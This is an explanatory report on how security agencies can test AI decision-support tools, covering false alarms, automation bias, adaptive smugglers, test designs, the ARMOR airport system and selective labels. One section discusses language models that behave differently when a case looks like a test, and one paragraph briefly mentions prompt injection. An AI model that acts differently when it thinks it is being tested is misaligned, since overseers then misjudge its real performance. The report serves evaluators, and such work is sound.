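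Stronger models could therefore help a great deal, provided they raise fewer false alarms. In the alert-sorting study described earlier, the language model with the best balance wrongly flagged 25 of 74 harmless alerts. At that rate, a cargo tool would flag nearly 3,400 harmless notices a week. Newer models have done far better on small benchmarks, but these have too few cases to establish a very low false-alarm rate. A tool that raises no false alarms on 50 harmless cases could still have a true rate of almost 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 harmless cases with no false alarms.

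Radiation screening at the border is a large-scale example of the problem. By October 2020, CBP had 1,250 radiation portal monitors, large panels that vehicles and containers pass between, according to the DHS inspector general (DHS OIG, 2022). Officers must resolve every confirmed alarm. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2016) explained that most cargo that sets off a monitor is unrelated to weapons, and that tile and granite, for instance, can contain natural uranium and thorium. The laboratory devised new settings that ignored more low-level radiation. Alarms fell by an average of 78% at seaports and 44% at land crossings, or more than 230,000 in total, according to Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016). These figures count only alarms, so they do not show whether the new settings would also miss more real threats.

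DHS had set similar priorities for an earlier generation of replacement monitors. GAO found that the department's criteria for success required a large cut in innocent alarms but only a marginal improvement in detecting certain nuclear materials. According to Satellite Today (2008), GAO had also warned that the department's test results might overstate the monitors' performance. CBP officials told GAO that tests of new monitors in a later programme had produced more nuisance alarms than planned.

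### Threats that inspectors rarely see

A low base rate also affects the people searching. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed bags. The less often an item appeared, the more often players missed it, and their detection of the rarest items was "disturbingly poor". Players are not trained officers and face no consequences for a miss, so the size of the effect may differ at a port. But Mitroff and Biggs were also concerned with professional work, and noted that cancer appears in about 0.5% of mammograms and one particular warning sign in fewer than 0.05%.

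The cargo agency's base rate of 0.1% lies between those two figures. An inspector who opened 20 random shipments a week would come across a threat about once a year. If the tool chose the shipments, the inspector would come across one about every three weeks. Seeing threats more often may make inspectors better at spotting them, a benefit that no test of the tool alone would measure. However, each kind of threat would still be very rare.

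In a controlled study where half the cases are threats, participants soon learn to expect threats and search accordingly, so they will probably perform better than they would on an ordinary shift.

Whether a stronger model helps depends on the job the agency gives people. If they search what the tool has flagged, a stronger model raises fewer false alarms, so a larger share of their searches find something. If they double-check the cases the tool has cleared, a stronger model leaves fewer threats for them to catch, and each one becomes harder to notice.

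### People who follow, ignore or misread the advice

To learn what happens when a person uses a tool, researchers need to measure the performance of the person alone, the tool alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that included all three measurements. It expressed the results as an effect size, g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

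People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The outcome depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI's advice.

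Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (g = −0.35). These figures suggest that the shortfall is not fading, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it disappeared when the earlier analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

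The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents also searched for studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Even so, the pattern matches the 2024 result in an almost entirely new set of studies.

These results don't show that an agency should remove the officer, because they are averages over set tasks and an officer at a port may know things that the tool does not. (The legal case for human review is a separate matter.) But an agency can't assume that an officer will catch the tool's mistakes while following its correct advice.

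#### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In 2003 the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the established practice of defaulting to automated settings made the accidents more likely. The opposite error, neglecting good advice, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

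*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both tendencies in a security task. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

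In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those rates include many rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets also did better in the practice rounds, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public.

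Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But their total for the cadets, 516 rounds, is close to the 524 expected for *all* the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). If the count includes rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, it would treat a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it as having rejected correct advice. The 45% would then be a poor measure of how often people rejected advice they needed.

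Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. What an agency tells its staff about a tool's test results may therefore affect how they use the tool, and a misleading claim that it is "95% right" could itself do harm.

Knowing a little about AI may also increase reliance. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the aircraft task with 9,000 adults. The estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% at its peak among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. These figures cover all changes of answer, including sensible ones.

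People who rely on the same tool can make the same mistakes. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small randomised trial in which student teams worked through simulated emergencies. Teams with access to a language model were neither faster nor more accurate than teams without it, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios every team that had it chose a wrong answer. Teams without it gave more varied answers. If every port uses the same ranking tool, a shipment it ranks too low at one port may pass at all of them.

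#### Misreading

People can also take advice seriously and still choose badly from it. In the medical trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random. An agency could run the same check on its officers. If they choose 200 shipments from the tool's 509 flags and find about 3.5 threats a week, they are doing no better than if they had chosen among the flags at random.

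Stronger models are less likely to remove this cause than any of the others. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the largest shortfall (g = −0.54) came where the AI was better than the person. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A better model will probably improve the overall result, but its users may be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

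### Orders that staff cannot carry out

A ranking can get a perfect benchmark score even if nobody could act on it. The cargo tool, for example, produced 509 flags, but the agency can inspect only 200 shipments. Other limits are harder to predict. A container may leave the port before an inspector arrives, the scanner may be out of service, or the top three shipments may be at three different ports, only one of which has the right specialist. If one in five of the chosen containers has left and staff do not replace them with others, weekly finds fall from 3.5 to 2.8, even though the ranking is no worse.

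CBP ran into a limit of this kind with its radiation monitors. It wanted officers to operate them remotely so that they could do other work between alarms. The upgraded monitors' new settings reduced alarms as intended, but GAO found that at some of the busiest ports, the monitors still raised too many nuisance alarms for remote operation because so many vehicles and containers passed through each day.

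A stronger model helps only if it has current information about staff, equipment and the location of each container. Otherwise, finding more suspicious shipments lengthens a list that staff already can't finish. A planning tool with this information could leave out impossible inspections and suggest the next best ones.

### Opponents who adapt

Smugglers can respond to an inspection policy, whereas a flood does not respond to a county's choice of flood defences. Smugglers might send harmless shipments to see which ones officers open, and then change the declared goods, the importer or the port. Old test cases record how smugglers behaved before the tool existed, so a score on those cases may start to go out of date as soon as the agency begins using the tool.

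Suppose smugglers learn enough to cut the cargo tool's catch rate from 90% to 45%. It now flags 4.5 threats a week instead of nine, and 200 inspections find about 1.8 instead of 3.5. Total flags fall only from 509 to 504, so the officers' screens look normal. Managers would see fewer seizures, but they might conclude that the tool was deterring smugglers.

This example shows how the loss would happen, but not how large it is in practice. Caballero and Jenkins list attacks on language models among the risks in national security. One such attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the model treats as an instruction. Caballero and Jenkins do not measure the effect of these attacks, and an agency that did would have good reason to keep the result secret.

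Agencies and their opponents can both use stronger models. A better tool may help an agency detect a new disguise, but a smuggler may use a similar tool to write a more convincing cargo notice. Random inspections offer some protection because they give an opponent no pattern to learn. Scanning every seventh container off a ship offers less, because a smuggler who counts the containers can predict which ones will be scanned.

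### Models that recognise a test

Language models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues give as a reason exam-style results may mislead. An ordinary scoring formula gives the same notice the same score wherever it comes from, but a language model responds to everything in its input, including signs that the case is artificial. In a test for the cargo agency, those signs could include unusually tidy notices, an instruction to use only the information provided, or a suspiciously high number of weapons.

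Being tested could make a model perform better or worse than it would in agency work. It might check more carefully than usual, and so earn a score that it won't repeat. Or it might treat a planted weapon as part of a game and propose a riskier response than it would in a real case.

A gap between test and live results does not prove that a model recognised the test. In the asthma case, switching from letters to free text changed the answer the model had to give as well as how the task looked. Related work on three small open models points to a simpler explanation. Internal features linked to medical concepts were active while the models read a case but inactive when they chose a letter. That would produce different results in the two formats even in a model that did not recognise the test.

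Testers could separate the effect of signs that the model is being tested from the effect of the answer format by giving a model the same notices with and without those signs and keeping the format constant. Stronger models are probably better at noticing such signs, so the effect of the signs may grow as models improve.

### When a test understates a tool's value

A tool can also perform better in the field than on a test. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' first experiment, models scored 6.4 percentage points lower in the exam format than when they gave free answers to patient-style messages. In the second, they scored 3.1 points higher in the exam format than with free text. An agency therefore can't correct a benchmark result by subtracting a standard amount.

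Some tests don't let a tool gather information that would make its answer more useful. On the four emergency cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. In a real conversation the patient could have replied, but the test ended after one message. Similarly, a test that requires an immediate verdict on a cargo notice gives no credit to a tool that would first request the missing invoice.

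The choice of participants can also lead a study to understate AI's benefit. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited through online piecework sites gained less from AI than other participants did. Trained officers might gain more than experiments with those recruits suggest, and the cadets' resistance to bad advice is encouraging.

Results may also differ in agencies that organise the work differently. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where the two divided the work, although other features of those experiments may account for some of the difference. A port could divide the work by having the tool clear up clerical mismatches and officers question shippers.

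Laboratory comparisons may also overstate how well people perform without the tool. A volunteer ranking 100 notices in a quiet room can read each one properly, but the cargo agency's staff face 10,000 a week and may never open most of them. Software can process them all. The fair comparison is with what those officers manage on a normal shift, and a tool that only matched the volunteers in the laboratory might easily outperform the officers.

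## Fixing the decision, the baseline and the measures before a test

To make that comparison, an agency has to find out what its officers achieve on a normal shift before the tool changes how they work. It should also settle other things early, including the measure, because a tester who picks the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one on which the tool did well.

Most of these preparations appear in *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), a checklist for police departments from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created to advise the President. NAIAC's law enforcement subcommittee, whose members included an assistant police chief, technology executives, academics and a civil liberties advocate, wrote the checklist as nonbinding advice.

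### Preparing the test

The first step is to name the decision that the tool will change. NAIAC wants police departments to write down what officers will do, stop doing or do differently once they have the tool. For the invented cargo agency, a usable description might be: "Every Monday the targeting supervisor chooses 200 shipments for inspection. She will now start from the tool's top 200 instead of the officers' list, and may replace any of them." This identifies who decides, when, and about how many cases, whereas "We will use AI in cargo targeting" is too vague. It also makes clear what stays the same, such as how inspectors search a container. If nobody can write a description like this, the tool may not change any decision, and a test would have no effect to detect.

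The agency should then record current practice. The cargo agency could spend several weeks logging the officers' lists, the hours they took, the inspections completed and what they found. The log should also cover the use of existing software and officers' hunches. Earlier practice is hard to reconstruct later, because officers who have used a tool for months may no longer choose as they once did. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, drew lessons from 25 benefit-cost analyses of homeland security research projects and called estimating the baseline "both challenging and indispensable".

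A test can compare the tool with alternatives other than present practice. Tambe (2011) argued in *Evaluating Deployed Decision-Support Systems for Security* that the useful question is which of the available alternatives to use, not whether a system is perfect. One alternative is usually a cheap fix to the current method. If the cargo agency could get the same gain by updating its old scoring rules, the tool's advantage over those rules would be a poor reason to buy it.

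Testers also have to choose a unit to count and compare, such as a shipment, an officer's shift or a week at one port. NAIAC warns that tools for prioritising tips "may require some creativity" here. Rankings are particularly difficult because only 200 shipments get an inspection, so each one that the tool moves onto the list pushes another off. If testers ranked half of a week's notices with the tool and half without it, the two halves would compete for the same inspectors. Comparing whole weeks or whole ports avoids that but leaves far fewer units.

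Testers next need to decide how to establish the ground truth, which NAIAC also wants to be independent of the tool. In a laboratory, they can choose which bags contain weapons. In the field, they depend on later searches, which have to be legal and thorough enough to find any weapon present.

An outcome measure can easily lose its independence from a tool if the tool's scores affect how thoroughly inspectors search. Suppose the scores are unrelated to whether a shipment contains illegal items, and that there are five such items among 100 high-scoring shipments and five among 100 low-scoring ones. Inspectors who can see the scores unpack the high-scoring shipments and find four of the five items. They scan the others quickly and find two. The records show twice as many finds among the high-scoring shipments, so the tool appears to work. Testers can prevent this by hiding the scores from inspectors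 or by requiring the same search for every shipment.

After that, the agency lists its measures. NAIAC divides them into "micro" measures, which describe performance case by case, and "macro" measures, which describe the whole system. For the cargo agency, micro measures would include missed threats, false alarms and the share of notices the tool did not score. Macro measures would include threats found per week, officer hours, delays to lawful cargo and complaints. NAIAC recommends collecting every measure that could plausibly be useful, because each extra one usually costs little.

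Comparing results with a baseline also requires that testers can observe every measure both with and without the tool. This rules out some popular figures for the comparison, such as the share of the tool's flags that were right, which testers can't calculate for a week without the tool. They can count threats found per 200 inspections in either case.

Some measures should be chosen to show whether errors affect some groups more than others. This can mean reconsidering the choice of unit. NAIAC points out that cars have no race or sex, so a test of vehicle checks has to specify whether it records these for the driver, the owner or everyone inside. NAIAC adds that a difference between groups is not automatically an injustice, and advises collecting data on other possible explanations.

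A long list of measures has a drawback. If testers compare 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The agency should therefore choose one main measure in advance and write down what results would count as success, harm and failure. The cargo agency might write:

- Success: at least one more threat found per week than the officers' baseline of three, from the same 200 inspections.
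- Harm: average delays to lawful cargo rise by more than four hours, or one group of importers gets many more inspections without more finds.
- Failure: the gain is below one threat a week at the end of the planned period, or supervisors replace more than half of the tool's list.

The agency should also decide what it will do after each possible result, including an inconclusive one. NAIAC's form has spaces for the length of the test and for a retest plan, but none for a pass mark, so an agency that uses it should add one. NAIAC recommends publishing the plan and the results even if the agency rejects the tool, which would make it harder to change the criteria quietly.

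### How the checklist ranks test designs

After settling what to compare, the agency chooses a test design, which determines whether it can attribute any difference to the tool. NAIAC ranks six designs and advises agencies to use the highest-ranked one they can manage. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Design | Comparison | Weaknesses NAIAC lists |
|---|---|---|
| Matched case study | Cases handled with the tool and similar cases handled without it | Very small samples; outside influences |
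| Before and after | The same agency before and after it adopts the tool | Small samples; outside influences |
| Difference-in-differences | The change at the agency and the change at another that did not adopt the tool | Spillover; dissimilar places; small samples; outside influences |
| Staggered rollout | Places that start using the tool at different times | Spillover; dissimilar places; small samples; outside influences |
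| Randomised trial | Cases or officers assigned by lot to work with or without the tool | Faulty randomisation; spillover; small samples; ethical limits |
| Blind randomised trial | The same, but staff do not know whether advice came from the tool | Faulty blinding; faulty randomisation; spillover; small samples |

To illustrate outside influences, NAIAC imagines a department that introduced a tool in December 2019. The pandemic then changed crime and policing so much that anyone comparing results before and after the tool's introduction could have mistaken the pandemic's effects, good or bad, for the tool's.

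A difference-in-differences design subtracts changes that affect sites with and without the tool alike. Suppose weekly finds at a port with the tool rise from three to five, while finds at a port without it rise from three to four because smuggling has increased. The estimated effect is (5 − 3) − (4 − 3), or one extra find a week. This estimate is valid only if finds at the two ports would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Spillover can also bias it, for example if officers at the first port tell colleagues at the second what they have learned from the tool.

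Matching has a different problem, because the matched cases may still differ in how easy they were to solve. One of NAIAC's own examples is a study of the Miami police's Real Time Crime Center, which supplies information to investigators. The study compared violent crime cases that had the centre's help with similar cases that did not, and found that the odds of clearing a case were 66% better with help. This is a smaller gain than it sounds. If police normally cleared 30% of cases, they would clear about 42% with the centre's help. The researchers adjusted for neighbourhood, type of crime and features of the case. But if the centre tended to help where a camera had caught something useful, some of those cases would have been easier to solve anyway.

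The table leaves out a drawback of the top-ranked design, the blind trial. In such a trial, the cargo agency would give inspectors a list of 200 shipments without revealing whether officers or the tool had compiled it. This tests the list fairly, but in ordinary use staff know that the advice comes from an AI tool and may trust it too much or too little, as the West Point cadets sometimes did. An agency may therefore need an unblinded trial as well. NAIAC also lists ethical limits only for the ordinary randomised trial, although withholding a useful tool from some cases raises the same objection in a blind trial.

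### A framework for security systems

Attacks are too rare to serve as the outcome measure, even in a perfect randomised trial. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, tried to work around this problem. They start from costs and benefits, where a good security system limits its own cost, the number of attacks and the damage attacks do. Testers often cannot measure these directly, so they use secondary measures, such as how many attacks staff stop, how much planning an attack would need and expert opinion.

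Taylor and colleagues then classify the available tests by their accuracy, their cost and the measures they can provide:

| Test | Accuracy | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theory analysis | High | Low | Relies on assumptions about attackers |
| Computer simulation of attacks | High | Low | Relies on its own assumptions |
| Experiments with people | Medium | Medium | Participants are not real attackers |
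| Count of foiled attacks | Low | Low | Nobody knows how many attempts succeeded |
| Red team (staff who play attackers) | Low | High | Few trials, hard to repeat |
| Expert evaluation | Low | Medium | Rarely gives numbers; experts differ |
| Estimate of deterrence | Low | Low | Nobody can observe abandoned attacks |
| Cost study | Medium | Low | Some costs, such as lost liberty, resist pricing |

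The accuracy column rates a calculation "high" and a realistic mock attack "low", which makes more sense if "accuracy" mostly means precision and repeatability. A calculation gives the same answer every time, but it may assume an attacker unlike any real one, so the column is a poor guide to which test to believe. Taylor and colleagues recommend combining as many types of test as possible, since each has different faults.

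### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

They applied the framework to a system their own research group had built. ARMOR, short for Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes, began scheduling vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007. Previously, police had run one checkpoint at a time, left it in place all day and moved it in a fixed order that eventually repeated, so anyone who watched long enough could have predicted where it would be.

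ARMOR treats the problem as a game in which the police choose how often to guard each place, and an attacker watches them and then picks the best target. The lecture slides *Game Theory and Security* (Tambe, 2022) give a small example with one patrol and two terminals. Higher numbers are better for the side they belong to.

| | Attack on terminal 1 | Attack on terminal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol at terminal 1 | Police 4, attacker −3 | Police −1, attacker 1 |
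| Patrol at terminal 2 | Police −5, attacker 5 | Police 2, attacker −1 |

If the police always patrol terminal 1, the attacker chooses terminal 2 and the police score −1. If the police toss a coin each day to choose the terminal, the attacker expects (−3 + 5) / 2 = 1 from terminal 1 and (1 − 1) / 2 = 0 from terminal 2. The attacker therefore chooses terminal 1, and the police expect (4 − 5) / 2 = −0.5.

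The best schedule puts the patrol at terminal 1 on 60% of days, chosen at random. The attacker then expects 0.2 from either terminal. The police expect 0.4 if the attack comes at terminal 1 and 0.2 if it comes at terminal 2. In the standard model, an attacker with no preference is assumed to pick the target that is better for the police, so the schedule's value to the police is 0.4. ARMOR solved much larger versions of this problem, with several types of attacker, and drew each schedule at random from the resulting probabilities.

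#### Mathematical evidence

Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better, by the model's own scoring, than six on a schedule that treated every terminal alike. ARMOR still scored higher when Taylor and colleagues changed the mix of attackers. The recommended checkpoint strategies barely changed when they multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. Changing the assumptions about how an undecided attacker would choose also made little difference.

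These checks are useful, but the comparison was almost certain to favor ARMOR. ARMOR computes the best schedule for a set of payoffs, which came from interviews with security experts, and the comparison scores the schedule with those same payoffs. In the small example, if the attacker would actually gain 4, not 1, from hitting terminal 2 while it was unguarded, the attacker would choose terminal 2 under either schedule. The police would then expect 0.2 from the "best" schedule and 0.5 from tossing a coin. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

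#### Laboratory evidence

To test the assumptions about attackers, the group paid volunteers according to how well they did in a game called "pirates and treasure", which stood in for planning an attack on a terminal. Players saw the possible rewards and, in some conditions, how often the pirates guarded each place. ARMOR's schedules beat evenly random ones in every condition, from those where players knew nothing about the defence to those where they knew it fully.

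The game with volunteers is better evidence than the calculation, because people do not always choose as the model predicts. But the volunteers were not terrorists, and the experimenters supplied the payoffs, so the game could not show whether the airport's payoffs were right. The experimenters also used evenly random schedules as the baseline, not the repeating sequence the airport had used.

#### Expert evidence and costs

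The head of the airport police said that ARMOR "makes travelers safer", and an assistant chief told Congress that the airport was safer partly because of it. Israeli transport security specialists called it a key part of the airport's defences. A University of Southern California news story (Gribben, 2008) reported that an analysis of the six-month pilot showed the system worked, but the story gave no figures. The people at the review included the software's developers and officials from the airport using it.

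Experts would probably have spotted an obvious fault, but they could not have seen how many attacks ARMOR prevented. Taylor and colleagues also noted that police could override the schedules but had not done so, and took this as a sign of confidence. Automation bias or a lack of time to make changes could equally explain it.

In 2010 nobody had measured what ARMOR cost. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues later put the cost at about $1.06 million and the median estimate of net benefit at $29 million, which makes the benefits 28.4 times the cost. They classified those benefits as cost savings, not as reduced risk, so the ratio is not evidence that attacks became less likely. Their research centre had funded ARMOR. *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), which covered airport patrols and air marshals, found that analysts can value a relative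 gain in security without knowing the absolute level. That finding depends on assuming rationality, so it does not replace counting outcomes.

### Seven stops in January 2009

The operational evidence looks the most concrete. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR-scheduled checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues called the record "not conclusive" but encouraging, and wrote that potential attackers appeared to be "caught at a high rate".

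The list does not support a claim about a rate, because it does not include how many vehicles police searched or how many armed drivers got past. It also does not establish that the drivers were potential attackers. Three of the seven stops led to no arrest. Police found 29 firearms, 22 of them in a single stop.

The list also lacks a comparison with earlier months. Police had begun running several checkpoints at once because their budget had grown, so they would probably have found more guns even without ARMOR. Suppose one checkpoint had typically led to three firearm stops a month. Two checkpoints would lead to about six, even on the old schedule, and chance alone would produce seven or more in about 39% of months. January 2009 was also only one of ARMOR's first 18 months, so testers would need to know whether it was typical.

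Later accounts do not settle the matter. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that airport police seized significantly more firearms and drugs after they began using ARMOR, but gives no numbers. Tambe's slides chart violations at the airport before ARMOR and from 2008 to 2010, and describe the comparison as uncontrolled. The extra checkpoints could account for some or all of the increase in seizures. Perrault and colleagues also report that police went on using ARMOR for another ten years, which is good evidence that they found it useful but not that it made attacks less likely.

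Taylor and colleagues proposed a better check. If the number of people detained at checkpoints rose after ARMOR arrived, while the number detained by other methods stayed flat or fell, ARMOR was probably an improvement. But extra checkpoints would produce the same pattern. A fairer measure would compare the number of stops that found a firearm per 1,000 vehicles searched before and after ARMOR arrived, with the search procedure unchanged. Researchers could not obtain such arrest figures because they were too sensitive, but an agency testing its own tool would have them.

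### Why nobody can count deterrence

Even that measure would miss deterrence, which may be the main benefit. If checkpoints persuade someone not to attack, that person never appears in the arrest records. To measure deterrence, testers would have to know how many attacks would have happened with weaker security, but they can only observe what happened with the security in place. A year without attacks is little evidence of deterrence if the years before it had none either. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) described evaluation of systems such as ARMOR as potentially "quite limited".

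Testers can measure some things that should discourage an attacker. They can estimate how long an attack would take to plan and how many people or what equipment it would need. Longer planning gives investigators more time to discover a plot, though a determined group may have time and money to spare. Records can show whether patrols have become harder to predict, as they did for the Coast Guard in Boston. A red team can report which targets it would avoid and why.

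Analysts can also add a "stay home" option to the game. In the two-terminal example, the attacker expects 0.2 from either target. If staying home is worth 0, the attacker still attacks, but any measure that lowers both expectations by more than 0.2 makes staying home the better choice. This result depends on the assumption that staying home is worth 0. Taylor and colleagues point out that some attackers may be set on attacking whatever the consequences, which analysts can represent by giving "stay home" a large negative value.

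ARMOR appeared on local television and in *Newsweek*, and experts thought its visibility helped to deter attackers. If so, a much simpler random schedule might have deterred them just as well if it had been well publicised.

Agencies must also decide whose security they are measuring. Taylor and colleagues count it as a success if an attacker gives up on the airport and goes elsewhere, because the airport police protect only the airport. A national agency responsible for every port can't use that definition, because a smuggler who moves to the next port is still its problem.

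### When a proxy improves and security does not

Without a count of attacks, agencies fall back on proxy measures such as seizures. A proxy is useful only if it rises and falls with security, and seizures can rise as security worsens or fall as it improves. Suppose that before the cargo agency has a tool, each week it finds three of the 10 threats and makes nine minor seizures, of counterfeit goods for example. The next table shows three possible results once the agency uses the tool, with inspections held at 200 a week.

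| Week | Threats sent | Threats found | Minor seizures | Total seizures | Threats that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Smuggling of threats doubles | 20 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| The tool favours easy finds | 10 | 2 | 28 | 30 | 8 |
| The tool deters smugglers | 5 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 3 |

When smuggling doubles, officers find twice as many threats without working any better, and twice as many threats get through. The tool that favours easy finds looks best because total seizures rise by 150%. A tool could come to favour easy finds if its makers trained it on all past seizures, most of which were minor. Security improves only in the last row, where total seizures fall.

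Counting threats separately from minor seizures exposes the tool that favours easy finds. It does not distinguish the other two cases, because the agency never sees the numbers in the first or last column of the table. The agency needs other evidence of how many threats inspectors miss, either from dummy weapons that testers hide in shipments or from random inspections over a long enough period, for example. It should arrange that evidence before the test starts, and decide then how it will interpret a fall in seizures, because managers could otherwise abandon the one tool in the table that worked.

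## Learning from records and from silent running beside live work

An agency can gather some of its evidence before any officer sees the tool's advice. It can use records of past cases, and it can run the tool on new cases without acting on the output. Once staff start using the tool, the agency can compare results over time and between sites. This is slower and costs more, but it is the only one of these methods that can show a change in results.

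### Replaying past cases

In a replay, testers run the tool on old cases and check whether it would have ranked the known threats near the top. The cargo agency could have the tool rank each week's notices from last year, then count how many of the threats inspectors found were in the top 200. A replay costs little and puts nobody at risk.

Testers have to use the notices as officers saw them at the time. If a clerk corrected an importer's name after a seizure, the corrected record gives the tool information that officers didn't have. Testers should also train the tool on older cases and test it on newer ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* recommends this for alert filters, for example by training on the first 70% of the records and testing on the last 30%. If testers mix the dates, the tool may learn a smuggling method from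 a December case and then get credit for detecting it in a case from the previous March. For tools that rank alerts, the survey recommends evaluating only as many top-ranked alerts as analysts can handle in a day, and comparing the result with a simple ranking by severity.

#### Selective labels

Even a careful replay has a problem that statisticians call selective labels, because the agency knows the contents only of the shipments that someone chose to open. Suppose in a typical week the officers choose 200 shipments to open and find three of the 10 threats. Testers replay that week with two tools. Tool A's top 200 contains six threats, but it shares only 40 shipments with the officers' list, and those 40 include two of the threats. Tool B has learned to copy the officers and picks the same 200 shipments.

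| | Threats in its top 200 | Threats the records show there | Score in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 6 | 2 | 2 out of 3 |
| Tool B | 3 | 3 | 3 out of 3 |

The replay ranks Tool B above Tool A, even though Tool B would add no finds and Tool A would double the number. Tool A's other four threats are in shipments that nobody opened, so the records show only that its list contains at least two. Adding more years of records would not help, because they also lack results for unopened shipments.

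The remedy is to open a random sample of the shipments that the officers would have passed over. Tool A's list has 160 shipments that the officers did not pick. Suppose inspectors use 20 of their 200 weekly inspections on a random draw from those 160, so that each shipment they open represents eight. If four of the 160 are threats, they will find one every two weeks on average. After 10 weeks they might have five finds, which gives an estimate of 5 × 8 / 10, or four threats a week. Because of chance, five finds would be consistent with anything from about 1.3 to 9.3 threats a week. After 40 weeks and 20 finds, the range would narrow to between 2.4 and 6.2.

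The 160 shipments that only the officers chose contain one threat. To make room for the sample, inspectors would skip 20 of those shipments and so miss about one threat every eight weeks. In this example they would find more threats in the sample than they would miss, but the agency could not know that beforehand.

The 9,640 shipments on neither list, which contain the last three threats, are a harder problem. If inspectors opened 20 of these a week at random, they would find a threat about once every three years. They might well open about 1,000 in a year and find nothing. That would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of these shipments contain a threat, which could still mean up to about 29 a week.

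Inspecting a random share of low-ranked cases reveals much more about common offences than about rare ones. If 2% of low-ranked cargo is misdeclared, 1,000 random inspections would find about 20 cases, enough to see what kinds of case the tool ranks too low. The agency should record that these inspections were random and note each shipment's chance of selection, so that later analysts don't mix them with inspections prompted by suspicion.

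### Silent running

Silent running, in which staff do not see the tool's output, requires a live data feed, a time-stamped copy of every ranking, and logs of what officers chose and what inspectors found. The agency should also keep the same version of the tool throughout, or record exactly when it changed.

Silent running exposes faults that a replay can miss, such as late notices and blank fields. If the data feed fails on a Sunday night, the ranking may not appear until noon on Monday, too late for a supervisor who assigns inspections at eight. The agency also learns how many cases the tool flags in a normal week and where the tool and the officers disagree. However, officers don't open any extra shipments during silent running, so selective labels remain a problem unless the agency adds the random sample. Silent running also can't show whether officers would follow the tool's advice.

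The great advantage of a silent run is that the tool cannot affect the events it predicts. If software sends a patrol to a street and no crime follows, the prediction may have been wrong, or the patrol may have prevented the crime. Reporters faced this problem when they tried to check Geolitica, formerly PredPol, a program that predicted where and when crimes would happen. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes how they avoided it by using data from Plainfield, New Jersey. Police there had bought the software but said they rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, so the city had unintentionally carried out something close to a silent run.

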